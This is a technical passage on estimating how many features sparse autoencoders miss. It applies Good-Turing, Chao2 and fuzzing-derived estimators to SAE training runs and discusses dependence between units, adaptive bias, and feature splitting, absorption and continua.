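Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested how well a latent's firing rate predicts whether it reappears in other training runs (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*). At each of three values of $k$, they trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They measured prediction by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing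 scores 0.5. At $k=64$, firing rate scored only 0.610.

The best single predictor was crowding, which Lim and colleagues defined as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It scored 0.816, and combining it with five other statistics, including firing rate, raised the score to 0.869. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought every run would have to learn the isolated ones. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that take up capacity in every run, while isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights.

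Another possible explanation is that a latent in a crowded region has more chances to match something by accident. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents fire. Across the evaluation tokens, the activations of stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90 at $k=64$, while the median for second-best matches was at most 0.03. Matches in crowded regions therefore seem genuine, and Lim and colleagues take the result as evidence that a match isn't just some nearby direction in a shared region. But they tested latents that reappear, and the singletons come from those that don't, so the shared-region explanation could still be right for the singletons.

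The low score for firing rate means that researchers can't use the missing mass across runs to estimate the missing mass across text. After the nine Pythia runs, the missing mass is 35% of the next run's latents. Those unmatched latents could account for a much smaller or even larger share of feature occurrences in text, depending on how often they fire. A researcher can measure that share by running the new SAE on a sample of text and counting what fraction of all firings come from its unmatched latents.

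Lim and colleagues' results also show how much dead latents can affect such a table. At $k=256$, 69% of the latents were dead and 3.4% were stable. Excluding the dead latents raised the stable share to about 16%. If they were kept, each run could add more than 5,600 of them to the singletons, by this report's calculation.

### What pooling runs gains

If separate runs find different useful features, the combined features should explain the activations better. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs in two ways. In naive bagging, they trained the SAEs from different random seeds and averaged their reconstructions. In boosting, they trained the SAEs one after another, each on the part of the activations that the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They tuned the individual SAEs to explain about 90% of the variance. They then compared both methods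 with a single SAE as wide as all eight together.

| Variance explained, from Gadgil and colleagues | One wide SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 94.6% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |

Pooling SAEs trained with different seeds helped on Gemma, but on the two smaller models it did worse than one wide SAE with the same number of latents. The comparison is an imperfect test of whether the extra runs found new features, because averaging can reduce random errors in the reconstruction even if all eight SAEs found the same features. Boosting reconstructed the activations best on all three models. Its later SAEs tended to learn narrower features. On Pythia-160M, for example, a latent in the first SAE responded to programming terms in general, while one in the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error"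 and "Java".

Some of the latents that bagging adds are near-copies of others. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions by switching off the 20 latents most related to gender. On a scale where 1 matches a classifier trained on balanced data, the wide SAE scored 0.047 for telling professors from nurses, boosting 0.066 and bagging 0.021. They suspect that the bagged dictionary contained more than 20 similar gender latents, so switching off 20 left others in place. An auditor who pools runs to avoid missing a feature should therefore check for near-copies before concluding that she has removed it.

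Boosting looks like the better way to find features the first run missed, but the estimators don't apply to its successive SAEs. Each SAE is trained to find what the earlier ones missed, so each feature should be found only once, and a large number of singletons doesn't indicate how many features remain. To estimate what a boosted search misses, a researcher would have to repeat the whole sequence from new seeds and treat each complete ensemble as one sampling unit. Gadgil and colleagues trained five such ensembles for each model, and the average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other ensembles was between 0.58 and 0.71.

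## When the samples are not independent

Each SAE in a boosted ensemble depends on the ones trained before it. Milder kinds of dependence affect nearly every feature search. Some only make an estimate less precise, while others make the search look more complete than it is.

The formula for the expected counts separates the two. If $Y_i$ is the number of units that contain feature $i$, the expected number of features found in exactly $k$ of $m$ units is

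$$E[Q_k] = \sum_i P(Y_i = k) = \sum_i \binom{m}{k} p_i^k (1-p_i)^{m-k}$$

The first equality holds even if features tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The second requires the units to be independent, so that finding a feature in one unit doesn't change its chance of appearing in another. Dependence between units therefore changes the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons, but correlation between features in the same unit does not.

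### Features that occur together

Suppose 100 rare features each have a 1% chance of appearing in a document, and a researcher samples 100 documents. She should expect about 37 singletons on average, whether or not the features are related. If the features appear independently, the count will usually be between 27 and 47. If all 100 always appear in the same documents, the count will be 100 in about 37% of searches and zero in the rest (calculated here from the formula).

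The Good-Turing estimate is proportional to $Q_1$, so it is still right on average, though the estimate from any single search could be far off. Correlation affects Chao2 more because Chao2 squares $Q_1$. When all 100 features are singletons, there are no doubletons, and Chao2 gives 4,900 unseen features even though the search has found every feature. Correlation can therefore bias Chao2 without changing the expected counts.

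Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe the same problem in fuzzing. In their invented program, most inputs execute 20 to 30 pieces of code, but those that take a rare branch execute about 1,000. When the hundredth input takes that branch, the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate of how many new pieces of code the next input will execute rises from 0.04 to 10.21.

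They instead estimate the chance that the next input reaches anything new. They adapt a method that Ma and Chao developed with Chinese quatrains in mind, where rhyme makes certain characters appear together. The method divides the number of units containing at least one singleton by the total number of units. In the example, the hundredth input raises this estimate only from 0.02 to 0.03.

Lee and Böhme tested both estimators on eight real programs. They ran a fuzzer with its adaptive features switched off, then generated the same number of inputs again and counted how many reached new code. The table gives the average error for five of the programs, as a multiple of the probability they observed.

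| Program | Good-Turing | Ma and Chao |
|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 8.50 | 0.14 |
| Freetype2 | 3.85 | 0.20 |
| Libxml2 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Libpcap | 15.87 | 4.71 |
| Libpng | 1.62 | 1.10 |

In one run on Freetype2, the fuzzer had 425 singletons after 24 hours, spread over 59 inputs. When it then ran as many inputs again as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of them reached new code. Comparing 425 with 58 somewhat understates Good-Turing's accuracy, because Good-Turing estimates the average number of new pieces of code per input, which can be much higher than the chance that an input reaches any.

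For documents, it is useful to know both the average number of missing features per document and the share of documents that are missing any. An average of one could mean one missing feature in every document or ten in every tenth document, and far more documents are fully covered in the second case. For training runs, Ma and Chao's method adds little. All nine Pythia runs would contain thousands of singletons, so the method would only predict that a tenth run will find something new.

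### Repeats within a document

A document about earthquakes is likely to activate earthquake latents many times, so its tokens are not independent draws. As an extreme case, suppose a sample contains 100 features that each fire eight times, all within one document. None of these features is a singleton or doubleton when we count tokens, so they add nothing to the Good-Turing or Chao2 estimates, and the search looks complete if there are no other rare features. If we count documents instead, all 100 are singletons. For a sample of 1,000 documents, Good-Turing predicts one new feature for every ten further documents.

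The document count is the better guide. Suppose that features of this kind each appear in an average of one document per sample, and always fire eight times when they do. If those firings were independent, a sample would miss about one such feature in 3,000. Because they come together, it misses 37%. Repetition makes a feature look eight times easier to find than it is, and also hides the singletons that would reveal the problem. In such a population, a search that finds 100 features in one document each should find about 50 in two documents and miss about 100. Applied to those document counts, Chao2 gives $100^2/(2 \times 50)$, or 100, which is correct. (These figures are calculated here.)

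*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) proves that repetition can make the Good-Turing estimate badly wrong. Its example is a sequence that usually repeats its previous symbol, but with probability $p$ draws a fresh one from a very large alphabet. With $p = 0.1$, an alphabet of 100,000 symbols and 1,000 draws, the sequence would contain about 100 different symbols, so the missing mass would be about 99.9%. A symbol is a singleton only if the sequence changes both before and after it, which happens about 1% of the time, so Good-Turing would estimate the missing mass at about 1% (both missing-mass figures are calculated here). A longer sequence doesn't fix this as long as the alphabet remains much larger than the sample.

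For each draw, their correction ignores all draws within a chosen window around it and checks whether the same symbol appears elsewhere in the sequence. The estimated missing mass is the share of draws whose symbol does not appear outside the window. In the token example, the correction would count all 800 firings towards the missing mass if the window were longer than a document, whereas Good-Turing counts none.

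How much data this requires depends on the mixing time $T$, which is roughly the number of draws after which the current symbol has little effect on later ones. With $n$ draws, the mean squared error is at most about $(T/n)\log(n/T)$, and no estimator can reduce this worst-case error by more than the logarithmic factor. A sequence of $n$ draws is therefore about as informative as $n/T$ independent ones. If $T$ were 500 tokens, a million tokens would be equivalent to only about 2,000 independent draws, and the window would need to be about 3,800 tokens (calculated here, ignoring constant factors).

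The proof assumes that each draw yields one symbol and that the researcher fixes the window in advance. Tokens carry many features at once, so the guarantee does not directly cover them, although the procedure is easy to apply to them.

### Choosing units and calculating intervals

A simpler remedy is to use units large enough to be roughly independent. Documents are usually better than tokens, but they can still be too small. Chapters of one book, pages from one website and copies of one news story are likely to share rare features, so it would be safer to treat each book, website or story as a single unit. This leaves fewer units, but it loses little information about features rare enough to appear in only one or two of them.

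A researcher can test whether her units are large enough by merging them in pairs, once with neighbours from the same source and once at random, and comparing the numbers of singletons. A feature found only in two neighbouring documents becomes a singleton when she merges those two, but usually remains a doubleton when she merges at random. If merging neighbours gives clearly more singletons, she needs larger units.

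The confidence interval should also allow for features that occur together. The Good-Turing estimate $Q_1/m$ is the average number of singletons per document, so its standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the singleton count across documents, divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For example, 100 singletons in 1,000 documents give an estimate of 0.1 new features per document. The standard error is about 0.009 if 100 documents have one singleton each, but about 0.031 if ten documents have ten each.

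For other estimators, a researcher can bootstrap whole documents. She draws $m$ documents at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varies. Drawing whole documents rather than separate tokens keeps together the features that occur together. However, the results centre on the wrong value, because each resample draws some documents twice, which turns their singletons into doubletons, and leaves out about 37% of documents.

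Leaving out one document at a time avoids the duplicates. If $\hat\theta_{(j)}$ is the estimate without document $j$, and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these estimates, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat\theta_{(j)} - \bar\theta\right)^2$$

This works poorly when there are so few doubletons that removing one document changes Chao2 drastically, but then no interval around Chao2 is very reliable.

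### What training runs share

Repeated runs usually share the model, the training text, the SAE architecture and the sparsity setting. Paulo and Belrose's runs also saw the text in the same order. Runs that differ only in random seed are still independent draws, but only from the dictionaries that this training setup can produce from this data in this order. For a wider conclusion, the runs are as closely related as tokens from one document.

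Suppose an SAE learns a feature with only one in ten data orders, but with those orders learns it whatever the seed. Ten runs that share a data order have a 90% chance of all missing the feature, compared with 35% for ten runs with different orders. If the shared order is one of the favourable ones, all ten runs find the feature, and the incidence table doesn't show that it was hard to find.

Agreement between such runs is therefore weak evidence of completeness. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard test of SAEs. They pair the latents of two runs one to one and average the absolute cosine similarity. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached about 0.80. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in eight dimensions, runs agreed more when they recovered the true features better, and the TopK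 SAE scored 0.97 against those features. But that SAE had exactly 16 latents and the correct sparsity. With unsuitable settings, the runs could all miss the same features and still agree.

A feature that the recipe can never learn has a detection probability of zero, so it contributes nothing to $E[Q_k]$ for any $k \geq 1$. If the model had a million such features, Chao2 would still be a valid lower bound, but it could be a million too low.

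Böhme gives the same warning about software testing, where an estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer limited to small inputs cannot find behaviour that requires large ones, just as a light trap does not catch insects that are not attracted to light.

### Varying the recipe

Training on different text, or with different architectures and sparsity settings, gives some of these features a chance to appear. The cleanest way to do this is to write a list of recipes in advance and choose one at random for each run. If the researcher picks recipe $r$ with probability $\pi_r$, and it finds feature $i$ with probability $p_{ir}$, the feature's overall detection probability is

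$$p_i = \sum_r \pi_r\, p_{ir}$$

The runs are again independent draws with constant probabilities, so the estimators apply. The total now covers every feature that at least one recipe on the list can find, but it still leaves out features that none of them can find. The probabilities depend on how often she chooses each recipe.

Training each recipe once can bias the estimators, though it may look like a fairer design. Suppose there are ten equally likely recipes and only one finds a certain feature, which it does every time. If a researcher draws ten recipes at random with replacement, the feature goes unseen 35% of the time and is a singleton (found in exactly one run) 39% of the time, which matches the formula for a detection probability of 0.1. If she trains each recipe once, the feature is always a singleton and never unseen. With many such features in the table, Chao2 would estimate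 that many features remain unseen when there might be none.

Features are also harder to match across different training recipes. Two architectures may represent the same feature with slightly different directions, so a threshold that works for two seeds of one architecture could create false singletons across architectures. Mixing recipes may widen the range of detection probabilities, which makes Chao2's lower bound looser.

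It would therefore be sensible to run several seeds of each recipe and estimate each recipe's total separately before pooling them. Comparing the recipes can also show which features one of them systematically misses. If a feature appears in all ten runs of recipe B and none of the ten runs of recipe A, its detection probability under A is below 26% with 95% confidence (calculated here). If many features show this pattern, an estimate of how many features A missed based only on A's singletons would probably have been too low.

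### A fixed number of latents

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so when one feature takes a latent, less room remains for the others, whereas an insect trap can usually hold another species. This makes detections correlated within a run. Because the correlation is within runs, it leaves the expected counts unchanged as long as each feature's detection probability stays the same from run to run.

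Whether the estimators work then depends on whether the same features win a latent in every run. In an invented example, a model has 1,100 equally distinct features, an SAE has 1,000 latents, and 900 of the features always get a latent. If the other 200 compete for the last 100 places and each wins half the time, ten runs have about an 82% chance of finding them all (calculated here), and will rarely miss more than one or two. If the same 100 always win, every run finds the same 1,000 features and misses the other 100. There are then no singletons, and every estimator gives zero for the number of missing features.

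Michaud and colleagues' model of training predicts the second outcome for simple features, because the best SAE uses its latents for the most common ones. Real training is random enough to produce many singletons, but this doesn't show that every feature has a chance of being learned. A wider SAE would learn some of the features that a narrower one leaves out.

### Searches that change as they go

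AFL, the fuzzer Böhme tested, keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to create further inputs, so each discovery makes nearby discoveries more likely. The estimators in his STADS framework assume that detection probabilities stay constant, and the error this causes is called adaptive bias.

One lucky input can make a large part of a program reachable, for example by containing the number that identifies a valid file type. In the image-library test, the count of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the sixth hour, then rose sharply. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, where many species live nowhere else. The number of species on the island can't be estimated from those found on other continents.

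Böhme expected the bias to fade as discoveries became less frequent. For four of six programs, the Chao1 estimates came within 10% of the reference value in 12 hours, and the other two took 48 hours. But the reference value was each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours, so this result shows that the estimates stabilized, not that they were correct. For the library libxml2, the average results at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths (calculated here), but after 800 hours the campaigns had found an average of about 10,800.

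Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that estimators in earlier evaluations systematically tended to underestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach. Their paper, published before the results, describes a planned experiment to test a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once there are as many doubletons as singletons. They will compare fuzzing with and without feedback, and use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable.

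The rule has been proved only for types that are all equally common, so adopting it for neural features would be risky. If detection probabilities fall as $1/j^{1.2}$ over infinitely many features, as in an extended version of Ayed and colleagues' simulation, singletons will outnumber doubletons by about twelve to one however long the search continues (calculated here). The nine Pythia runs had more than twice as many singletons as doubletons under every assumption used earlier.

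Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, proposed two kinds of correction. Lee and Böhme describe one of each. The Reset estimator counts singletons only in the period since the fuzzer last changed its set of starting inputs, or in the last few such periods. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each starting input $t$ and averages the results:

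$$\sum_t q_t\,\frac{Q_1^{(t)}}{n_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the chance that the fuzzer will choose starting input $t$ next, $n_t$ is the number of times it has done so, and $Q_1^{(t)}$ is the number of singletons in that input's record. Special rules cover records with no uses or no singletons. In the original experiments, Mean Local performed best, and Reset's estimates were sometimes too low. Lee and Böhme then replaced the singletons in Mean Local with Ma and Chao's count, which reduced the error by up to a factor of ten compared with Good-Turing.

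Ordinary repeated runs of an SAE don't need these corrections, because one run's result has no effect on the next. Adaptive bias appears when a researcher changes the recipe in response to what she has found, or counts new latents while a single SAE is still training. She can avoid the second case by freezing the SAE before passing text through it.

Resetting would mean starting a new incidence table whenever the recipe changes. This is sound, but it discards earlier runs that may have taken days to train, whereas a fuzzer can replace its lost data in minutes. Waiting for the bias to fade is also impractical because training runs are so slow. Böhme's fuzzer generated 63.6 million inputs in its first 12 hours, while Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment had 96 runs.

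Mean Local could be adapted to pooled recipes by keeping a separate record for each recipe. It would need several runs per recipe, because after one run every latent is a singleton. It would also tend to overestimate what the next run adds to the pool, since a feature that is new to one recipe may already have been found under another. The control in Attanayake and colleagues' plan is easier to copy. A researcher can run a second search, with recipes fixed in advance, alongside the one that responds to its own results, and apply the estimators only to the second.

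## When features split, merge or form a continuum

Richness counts distinct things, so it only makes sense if those things stay the same as the search grows. A beetle species remains one species however many traps the surveyor sets, but a wider dictionary can replace one latent with three or combine two into one. If latents kept splitting and merging as dictionaries widened, there would be no total to estimate, and the number of singletons would depend partly on how finely each SAE had divided the same material.

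Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that such a list may exist and that wider SAEs recover more of it.

### Splitting and absorption

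Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. This feature splitting raised the count by two, although the network had not changed.

Absorption changes what a latent responds to without changing the number of latents. Peng and colleagues give an example from SAEs trained on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. An SAE with 512 latents had a latent for words beginning with "a", which fired on 96% of test words beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the equivalent latent still fired on every word beginning with "ah" but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab". A separate latent fired on 87% of the "ab" words. Its direction was mostly "ab" with some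 of the "a" direction mixed in, so it could represent both features by itself.

The two "a" latents point in much the same direction, so a matching rule based on decoder vectors would probably pair them. A rule based on when they fire might not pair them, and they would then count as two features.

### Novel latents and finer versions of old ones

Leask and colleagues use a method they call stitching to separate a wider SAE's new latents from its finer versions of latents in a narrower SAE. They add one latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE is reconstructing the same thing twice, so the latent is a version of something the narrower SAE already had.

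Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so latents are classified by decoder cosine similarity instead. A latent in the wider SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE is below 0.7 on GPT-2, or below 0.4 on Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues found 657 latents in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents that had low similarity to any latent in an SAE half as wide. One of these novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrower SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. The gap for the wider SAE was only 0.29, so the narrower SAE seems to have missed something real.

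Some of the other latents resembled several old latents at once, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined them. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a narrow SAE could learn six latents, and a blue square would activate two of them. A wider SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no extra information. Combining can distort a feature count more than splitting does, because the number of combinations grows multiplicatively with each added property. Three properties with ten values each need 30 latents if each value has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does.

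Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each latent with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE.

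The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its results don't show that the 49,152 latents are just combinations of about 2,300 features. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a width to suit the task. They studied only two language models, and their SAEs were all smaller than those Templeton and colleagues trained.

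### When the sparsity setting is wrong

Like width, the number of latents an SAE may activate on an average input can change what each latent represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from five features, with two active on average and the fifth tending to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that could activate two latents learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the first four features each absorbed part of the fifth. When the features tended not to occur together, the latents instead took on a negative part of the fifth.

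The SAE mixed features because mixing improves reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents. The trained SAE mixed features in every latent and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Allowing 18 active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

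The correlations come from the data, so they should push every run in the same direction whatever its random seed. Several runs could therefore learn the same wrong feature, and the incidence table would list it among the most reliable finds. This is an inference, since the experiments did not compare latents between runs. It suggests that choosing the sparsity setting with the fewest singletons is risky. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed more when fewer latents were active, so that choice would favour settings that may be too strict.

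A correct latent's direction should have almost no overlap with most inputs, because most inputs don't contain its feature. A mixed latent overlaps with many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this difference to estimate how many latents should be active on each input. They calculate the overlap between every latent's direction and every input in a batch, sort the values from highest to lowest, and take one well down the list. On synthetic data, this value was lowest when the number of active latents was correct. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Small groups of latents were also best at identifying known concepts at roughly that number. Many public SAEs activate fewer than 100 latents per input.

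The method is only a guide, because on Gemma the value stayed nearly flat over a long range above 200 active latents. At 750, some latents appeared to have become purer and others more mixed, so different features may need different settings.

### Features that form a continuum

Some features may have no natural divisions at all. The day of the year, for example, could be a position on a circle, which would make it one of the manifolds in Michaud and colleagues' model of training. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and its loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when $n_i$ latents cover it, the best SAE with $N$ latents minimises

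$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

When $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the solution is

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The harmful case is $\beta < \alpha$. The exponent is then below $-1$, and the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents, and an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features (both figures calculated here).

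In the simulation, a single manifold limited an SAE with 100 million latents to learning 3 million features, and that manifold was also the most common feature. The model assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so it leaves out absorption and superposition.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on two exponents that nobody has measured directly. To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05. For $\alpha$, they suggest borrowing the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which earlier researchers estimated at 0.07 and 0.34. Both are above 0.05, which would put SAEs in the harmful regime, but Michaud and colleagues call this estimate highly speculative.

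They also plotted how often latents fire in two of the Gemma Scope SAEs and found slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative (calculated here). The firing rates are therefore weak support for either regime.

The best evidence against the harmful regime comes from the synthetic manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, as they would if a feature varied in strength. The loss on these manifolds levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. If SAEs were covering real manifolds finely, many latents should have nearly identical neighbours, but few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined. In one of these SAEs, some latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97,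 but the neighbour was always dead. Close neighbours were more common in SAEs trained on an image-recognition network, though these may have been duplicates.

If a search does include manifolds, the count depends heavily on the merging rule. Suppose each run covers a circle with 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart. Wherever each run's latents start on the circle, one-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.7 can pair them all, so the table shows 24 features, all found in every run. Treating every pair above the threshold as a match and merging chains of matches gives one feature. The greedy merge that Gerasimov and colleagues used gives between four and six, depending on the order. All these counts were calculated for this report.

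### The case for a fixed list

The evidence so far could mean that there is no list to complete, or that SAEs with unsuitable settings give a distorted view of one. Peng and colleagues defend the second possibility. They start from a postulate about the vector $f(x)$ with which a model represents an input $x$:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are $M$ directions of unit length, and $z(x)$ lists how active each feature is. Activities are never negative, and at most $K$ features are active on any input. The directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels out, so that $z(x)$ can be recovered from $f(x)$. In this model, $M$ is the richness to estimate.

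Their first theorem concerns other dictionaries that represent $f$ exactly and meet the same condition on cancellation. It assumes that any $K$ features can occur together, with strengths that vary freely. No alternative can then represent every input with fewer than $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. Any alternative with exactly $M$ directions and at most $K$ active features per input is the same dictionary in a different order.

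The blue-square dictionary, which uses one active latent where the simpler dictionary uses two, contradicts this only if blueness and squareness always occur in the same proportion. If one input can be strongly blue and faintly square, and another the reverse, a single direction can't represent both. The disagreement about combined features therefore depends partly on whether real features vary in strength independently, which nobody has established.

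The theorem doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than $M$ directions and $K$ or more active features. An SAE that is too wide could therefore still contain surplus latents, so we could not infer $M$ from the number of latents.

A second theorem covers SAEs that are too narrow. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features less common than the $m$-th. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

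$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the SAE grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the theorem guarantees a longer and longer run of features, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It fits the rough frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found for concepts, and gives the search a fixed order.

The guarantee is weak, though. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number of features grows only as the cube root of the SAE's width, so an SAE 1,000 times as wide is guaranteed only ten times as many (calculated here). Peng and colleagues report that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

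The theorem also makes strong assumptions. Every input has exactly $K$ active features, the SAE can use at most $K$ latents per input, and training gets within a constant factor of the best possible loss. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other. A third theorem relaxes this last condition for families in which a parent feature, such as "pet", is always active when a child feature, such as "dog", is active. It predicts that a wide enough SAE will have separate latents for the parent and the children.

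### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. If wider SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones, many latents in a narrow SAE should have a match in every wider one. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five wider SAEs, at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

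That width gives the most favourable percentage they tabulate. The table shows their results for Gemini, with a capture-recapture estimate calculated here from the matches between two seeds of the same width.

| Width | Latents matched in another seed | Latents matched in every wider SAE | Estimated total from two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 560 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 4,700 |
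| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 60,000 |

Fewer than half of the latents at width 32,768 passed, even though they had only two wider SAEs to match, which makes the test easier. The last column also shows that the estimators would still fail with a fixed list. Each estimate covers roughly what an SAE of that width can recover, and it rises a hundredfold as the SAE grows, even if $M$ never changes.

For a second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair of SAEs. Principal components matched much less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement. Some pairs shared training datasets, which probably raised the higher figures. Latents that fired often in both collections were the most likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts.

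The third test looked for features that disappear and then return as width increases. The "a" latent is the clearest case. The share of "ab" words on which it fired fell from 96% at width 512 to 24% at width 2,048, then rose to 95% at width 131,072, where separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" also existed. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available to a family of related features. With one latent for pets, dogs and cats, the SAE learns a blend. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. For both broad and narrow categories of word prefixes, places and species, the best single latent was most accurate on average at one of the two largest widths.

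In these SAEs, however, the number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at the smaller widths too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that overly strict sparsity settings may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with the synthetic experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments had only 35 to 44 active latents on average, so some of their combined latents may have the same cause, which could be tested by repeating the stitching with more active latents. Still, allowing more active latents did not make matches across widths more common overall. At width 4,096, the share of Gemini latents matched in every wider SAE fell to 58.7%.

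Both groups also decompose latents, but in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a wide SAE as combinations of a smaller set. Peng and colleagues describe the latents of narrow SAEs as combinations of latents from their widest SAE, and use those wide-SAE latents as stand-ins for indivisible features. Both decompositions are readable, so readability doesn't show which set is more basic. An SAE with more than 131,072 latents might split the stand-ins too.

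An embedding model's output summarises a whole text, while most of the SAEs discussed so far work on a network's internal activations at single tokens. The results may not hold for internal activations, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test.

### Choosing what to count

A researcher can estimate completeness without settling this dispute, but she has to choose a unit that changes as little as possible when features split or combine.

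A researcher can count only the novel latents when she moves to a wider SAE. Pooling the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents by one-to-one matching gives at least 1,536 features, because at most 768 pairs can match. Starting with the 768 and adding only the 657 novel latents from the wider SAE gives 1,425. By this count the wider SAE adds 657 features, at least 14% fewer than the 768 or more that it adds under pooling (calculated here).

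A cosine threshold can still misclassify combinations of old features as novel. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it just counts as old at a threshold of 0.7. One that combines three equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it looks novel. A useful check is to add apparently novel latents to the narrower SAE and see whether the error falls.

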